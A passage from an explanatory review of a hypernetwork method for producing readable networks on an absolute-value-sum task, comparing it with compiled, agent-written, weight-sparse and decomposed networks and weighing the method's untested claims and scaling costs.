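Zhou (2026), in *Universal Hypernetworks for Arbitrary Models*, later trained one hypernetwork to write weights for a much wider range of architectures, using descriptions of each weight's position and of the whole network. In three of four families of image and text networks, accuracy was about the same on architectures outside the training set as on those in it. In the fourth, a family of image networks of varying depth, it fell from 88.4% to 84.3%. Zhou attributes most of the drop to one network that was deeper than any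 in training and performed very badly. Good results within or near the training range are therefore weak evidence about much larger networks. Generalizing to larger networks may be easier on the L1 task, because every input plays the same role however many there are.

### The same network trained directly

As a baseline, Liao and colleagues trained the same 16-48-1 network directly with Adam, a widely used form of gradient descent. It reached a lower loss than the networks the hypernetwork generated, though the paper doesn't give the size of the gap. A diagram of the network looked tangled, and the researchers found no clear pattern in its weights or activations.

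They only suspect that it uses the messier version of pudding, but the arithmetic works. Suppose an input has five hidden neurons of its own, three that respond to positive values and two that respond to negative values, and each contributes a slope of size 0.4. The total slope is 1.2 to the right of zero and −0.8 to the left. It changes by 2 at zero, as it should for an absolute value, but both slopes are too high by 0.2. If the leftover neurons, which connect to all the inputs, contribute −0.2 times this input, the slopes become 1 and −1. If the input has one neuron of each sign and they are equally strong, no correction is needed and the result is the double-sided algorithm. A single neuron gives the pudding algorithm.

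Each input to the Adam-trained network would need its own correction, so the plain sum of the inputs would not be enough. The leftover neurons would need a different weight for each input. According to the hypothesis, these weights also have random signs, which would explain much of the network's tangled structure.

The slopes alone can't confirm this, because any accurate L1 network must have slopes close to 1 and −1. The distinctive prediction is that some hidden neurons have a single dominant incoming weight, while the rest stay on a nearly straight part of the swish curve for almost all inputs. Both properties would be easy to measure in a network with 48 hidden neurons, but the paper reports no such test.

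## How does the approach compare with other ways of making networks readable, and where does it fall short?

Liao and colleagues' hypernetwork pushes target networks towards readable weights but doesn't guarantee them, and people still had to work out the networks' algorithms afterwards. The method therefore lies between interpretability by design, where researchers build or train a network so that people can read its workings, and after-the-fact analysis, where they try to explain an ordinary trained network.

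### Writing the weights directly

The compiler Tracr is a clear case of interpretability by design, because it turns a program written by a person into the weights of a transformer. No new algorithm can emerge, and nobody needs to test whether the network is readable. *Tracr* (2023) recommends using compiled networks to test interpretability tools, since researchers already know what the tools should find, but rules out compiling full language models.

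AI agents can now write the weights instead. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent a small transformer and a task to solve without any training. The agent sets every weight in code, sees how many of 200 examples the network gets right, and revises the code. Claude Opus 5.5 worked on 13 algorithmic tasks, such as multiplication and sorting, twice each. All 26 runs reached 100% accuracy on 2,000 new examples. On average, the agents reached nearly perfect accuracy within the first tenth of their attempts and spent the rest shrinking the network from about 3,400 parameters to about 200.

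The agents mostly used known algorithms. To find the greatest common divisor of A and B, one network repeatedly replaces them with |A − B| and the smaller number until one is zero. Each step takes three ReLU neurons, enough for either the double-sided or the pudding identity. Mehta and colleagues write that current agents combine ideas from their prior knowledge and don't invent new principles. A hypernetwork has no such knowledge, which is an advantage for discovery.

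Mehta and colleagues also tested readability. Opus 5.5 described each finished network in at most 200 words, and a fresh session rebuilt the network from that description. All the rebuilt algorithmic networks were 100% accurate, but this alone proves little because an agent can solve these tasks without a description. The network sizes show that the descriptions conveyed the design as well as the task. Rebuilt networks typically had 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, while networks built without a description had about 2,000 times as many.

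### Training with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues fixed only the number of connections. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Gradient descent can still find any algorithm that fits within this limit. For each of 20 simple Python tasks, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do the task. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary transformer with the same loss.

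The researchers tested each circuit by freezing everything outside it at its average value, and the model still did the task. When they removed the circuit instead, performance fell sharply. One circuit determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this signal and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. This supports their explanation, because they were unlikely to predict a mistake nobody had seen yet by luck.

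These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Explaining one circuit by hand took about a day. Gao and colleagues describe circuit size as only a proxy for interpretability.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, automated the interpretation of individual weights. A language model writes a short rule for when a weight matters, and a program tests the rule by switching the weight off everywhere except where the rule applies. If the rule is right, this should do little harm, while switching the weight off only where the rule applies should do nearly as much harm as removing it altogether. In the sparse model of Gao and colleagues, 37% of the sampled nonzero weights passed on the text used to write the rules, but only 15% passed reliably on new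 text. In Pythia-70m, an ordinary model, the share fell from 12% to 0.4%. Nearly all the explanations that seemed to work for the ordinary model were wrong or too specific, which suggests that a plausible explanation from any method needs further testing.

### Taking a trained network apart

Liao, Liu and Tegmark also worked on MIPS, a method that turns trained networks into code, described in *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024). MIPS searches for the smallest recurrent network that does a task perfectly. A recurrent network reads a list item by item and keeps a running state. MIPS then simplifies the weights, matches the network's internal states to bits or whole numbers, and looks for short formulas that link one state to the next. The result is a Python program, and a task counts as solved only if the program is 100% accurate.

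MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including computing the absolute value of a whole number. Because the networks learn only from examples, they could learn a new algorithm, but the paper's main example is a familiar one, binary addition with a carried digit. The researchers proved that this program is correct for any binary numbers, which looking at a drawing could not establish. But MIPS assumes that the network has a limited set of distinct states, and it failed on tasks where the network stored continuous quantities. It would need changes to handle the L1 task, whose inputs are continuous.

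*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weight matrices of a trained language model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces that add up to the original weights. The pieces are trained so that only a few of them matter for any one input, and nothing about the model's algorithm is fixed in advance. To test the result, an optimiser searches for the most damaging way to remove pieces that supposedly don't matter. The model's output changed moderately after 20 steps of this search and drastically after 320. The researchers also changed the model's predictions of emoticons by editing a single piece, though they admit they picked this example because it looked easy.

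### Is a simple network a readable one?

Bushnaq and colleagues point out that most interpretability methods look for short descriptions, but differ in what they describe. Their own method looks for a short description of the parameters a model uses on each input. They would prefer a short description of the computation itself, but they write that the field lacks a principled, general measure of how simple a computation is.

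Liao and colleagues instead measure the information needed to specify a target network's weights. Their premise is that weights that take little information to specify are easy to read, and the three algorithms give it mixed support.

Liao, Liu and Tegmark rank the convexity algorithm as the simplest of the three, but it is also the least exact. Its recipe is short, but no neuron has an identifiable job, and it takes a separate calculation to find that the output roughly follows the Euclidean length of the input. A person can therefore know exactly how the hypernetwork makes such a network without knowing what the network does.

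The pudding algorithm also shows that a simpler network is not always easier to read. Networks with random assignments have a much lower KL total than networks with memorised ones, but both are equally easy to read because their drawings look the same. The double-sided algorithm, the one people would write themselves, appears only when the penalty on information is lowest.

All three of the hypernetwork's algorithms are more orderly than the tangled network that Adam produced, but the KL penalty may not be the main reason. At the lowest values of β, where the penalty is close to zero, the hypernetwork could have generated weights like Adam's, which had a lower loss, yet it still generated orderly ones. The order may come from the shared rules, or from patterns learned at higher values of β, since one hyperhypernetwork is used for all values. Training a hypernetwork without the KL penalty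 would help to separate these explanations, but the paper reports no such run.

### How strong are the objections?

The paper tests its approach on only one task, adding up absolute values, which has a known answer. This made the algorithms easy to check, though two of them still surprised the researchers. It also made the networks easier to interpret, because a reader who knows what a network must compute can look for identities that produce |x|. On a task that nobody knows how to solve, a reader would have to interpret an orderly diagram without that clue.

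Judging readability by eye is a more serious weakness. Running the paper's formula for the imperfect pudding networks on a few vectors would have shown that it can't be taken literally. Both MIPS and the rebuilding test of Mehta and colleagues require an explanation that can be run. The classification by order parameters doesn't provide the missing check, because the researchers designed those parameters around patterns they had already seen.

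The paper does not report several better tests that would be easy to run on a network this small. In a clean pudding network that uses ReLU(−xᵢ), deleting the hidden neuron for the third input should lower the answer by about 2|x₃| when x₃ is negative and leave it nearly unchanged when x₃ is positive. In a double-sided network, the drop should be about |x₃|, again for only one sign of x₃. In a convexity network, the effect of deleting a neuron should depend on all 16 inputs. Because of their leak, the imperfect pudding networks should also give answers that are too low when most inputs have the same sign.

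It is reasonable to accept somewhat lower accuracy than Adam's in exchange for readability, and weight-sparse transformers involve a similar trade-off. But Gao and colleagues compare circuits at equal loss, and the L1 experiments include no such comparison.

Liao and colleagues also don't compare the hypernetwork with simpler ways of tidying a network, such as penalising nonzero weights or pruning weak ones. Based on a rough count of nonzero parameters, these methods might also have led them to the pudding algorithm. A clean double-sided network needs 65 nonzero parameters: 32 weights into the hidden layer, 32 out of it and an output bias. A clean pudding network needs only 51. It has 16 weights for the assigned neurons, 16 weights and a bias for a neuron that carries the plain sum, 17 weights to the output and an output bias. Training that minimised this number would therefore favour the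 pudding algorithm.

Liao gives the best reply in the thesis, stressing that sparsity, equal weights and duplicated circuits all appeared without any sparsity penalty. Such a penalty rewards having few connections but not matching ones, so it could leave 16 circuits that all look different. But Liao overstates the point by adding that the model makes "no structural assumptions", because the hypernetwork's shared rules favour duplicated circuits by design.

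The target network has only 865 parameters, and the amount of computation the hypernetwork needs makes it hard to use much larger ones. For the 16-48-1 network, the attention heads make more than 50,000 comparisons between weights in each of the hypernetwork's four layers, on both the encoder and decoder sides. The number of comparisons grows faster than the number of weights. A single layer that connects 4,096 neurons to 4,096 others, an ordinary size in language models, has about 17 million weights and would need about 137 billion comparisons per hypernetwork layer at every training step.

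This objection is less serious because the extra compute goes only into generating the weights. The finished target network takes no more compute to run than any other of its size, unlike a weight-sparse transformer. Some hypernetworks could also generate networks larger than those they trained on, though the largest on the published map have only about 2,600 parameters.

The researchers write that they mostly treat the hypernetwork as a "black box". It generates readable networks, but it is larger than they are and the researchers can't read it. Its own weights come from a third network. Mehta and colleagues make a similar complaint about weight-generating networks in general, which rarely come with an explanation for the weights they produce. This doesn't matter much for understanding a single target network, just as one can follow a program without knowing how its programmer thinks. It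 matters more for the claim that a hypernetwork has learned a general algorithm for vectors of any size, because that claim is about the hypernetwork's own rule, which nobody has written down.

### What came of it

Liao and colleagues called their work a "preliminary report" and hoped to move on to more complicated, realistic problems. There is little sign that other researchers have taken up the method. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim mention it in their reviews of related work, and Mehta and colleagues leave it out of their overview of networks that generate weights. The preprint doesn't link to code, whereas the papers on MIPS, weight-sparse transformers and parameter decomposition all do. Anyone working from the preprint alone would have to rebuild three nested networks from its appendix and guess some settings, such as how often to use each value of β in training.

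Liao and Gu later used the compression principle in CompressARC, which solved a fifth of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. CompressARC trains a new network on each puzzle alone, for 2,000 steps or about 20 minutes. A conventional image network trained on the same data solved 0.75%.

The L1 hypernetwork treats all hidden neurons alike and needs extra information to single one out. CompressARC's network similarly treats all colours, rotations and reflections of the grid alike, and needs extra information when a puzzle breaks one of these symmetries. In both cases, a KL term measures that information and training keeps it small. But the benchmark scores only the finished grids, so it doesn't measure whether anyone can read the 76,000 weights that produced them.
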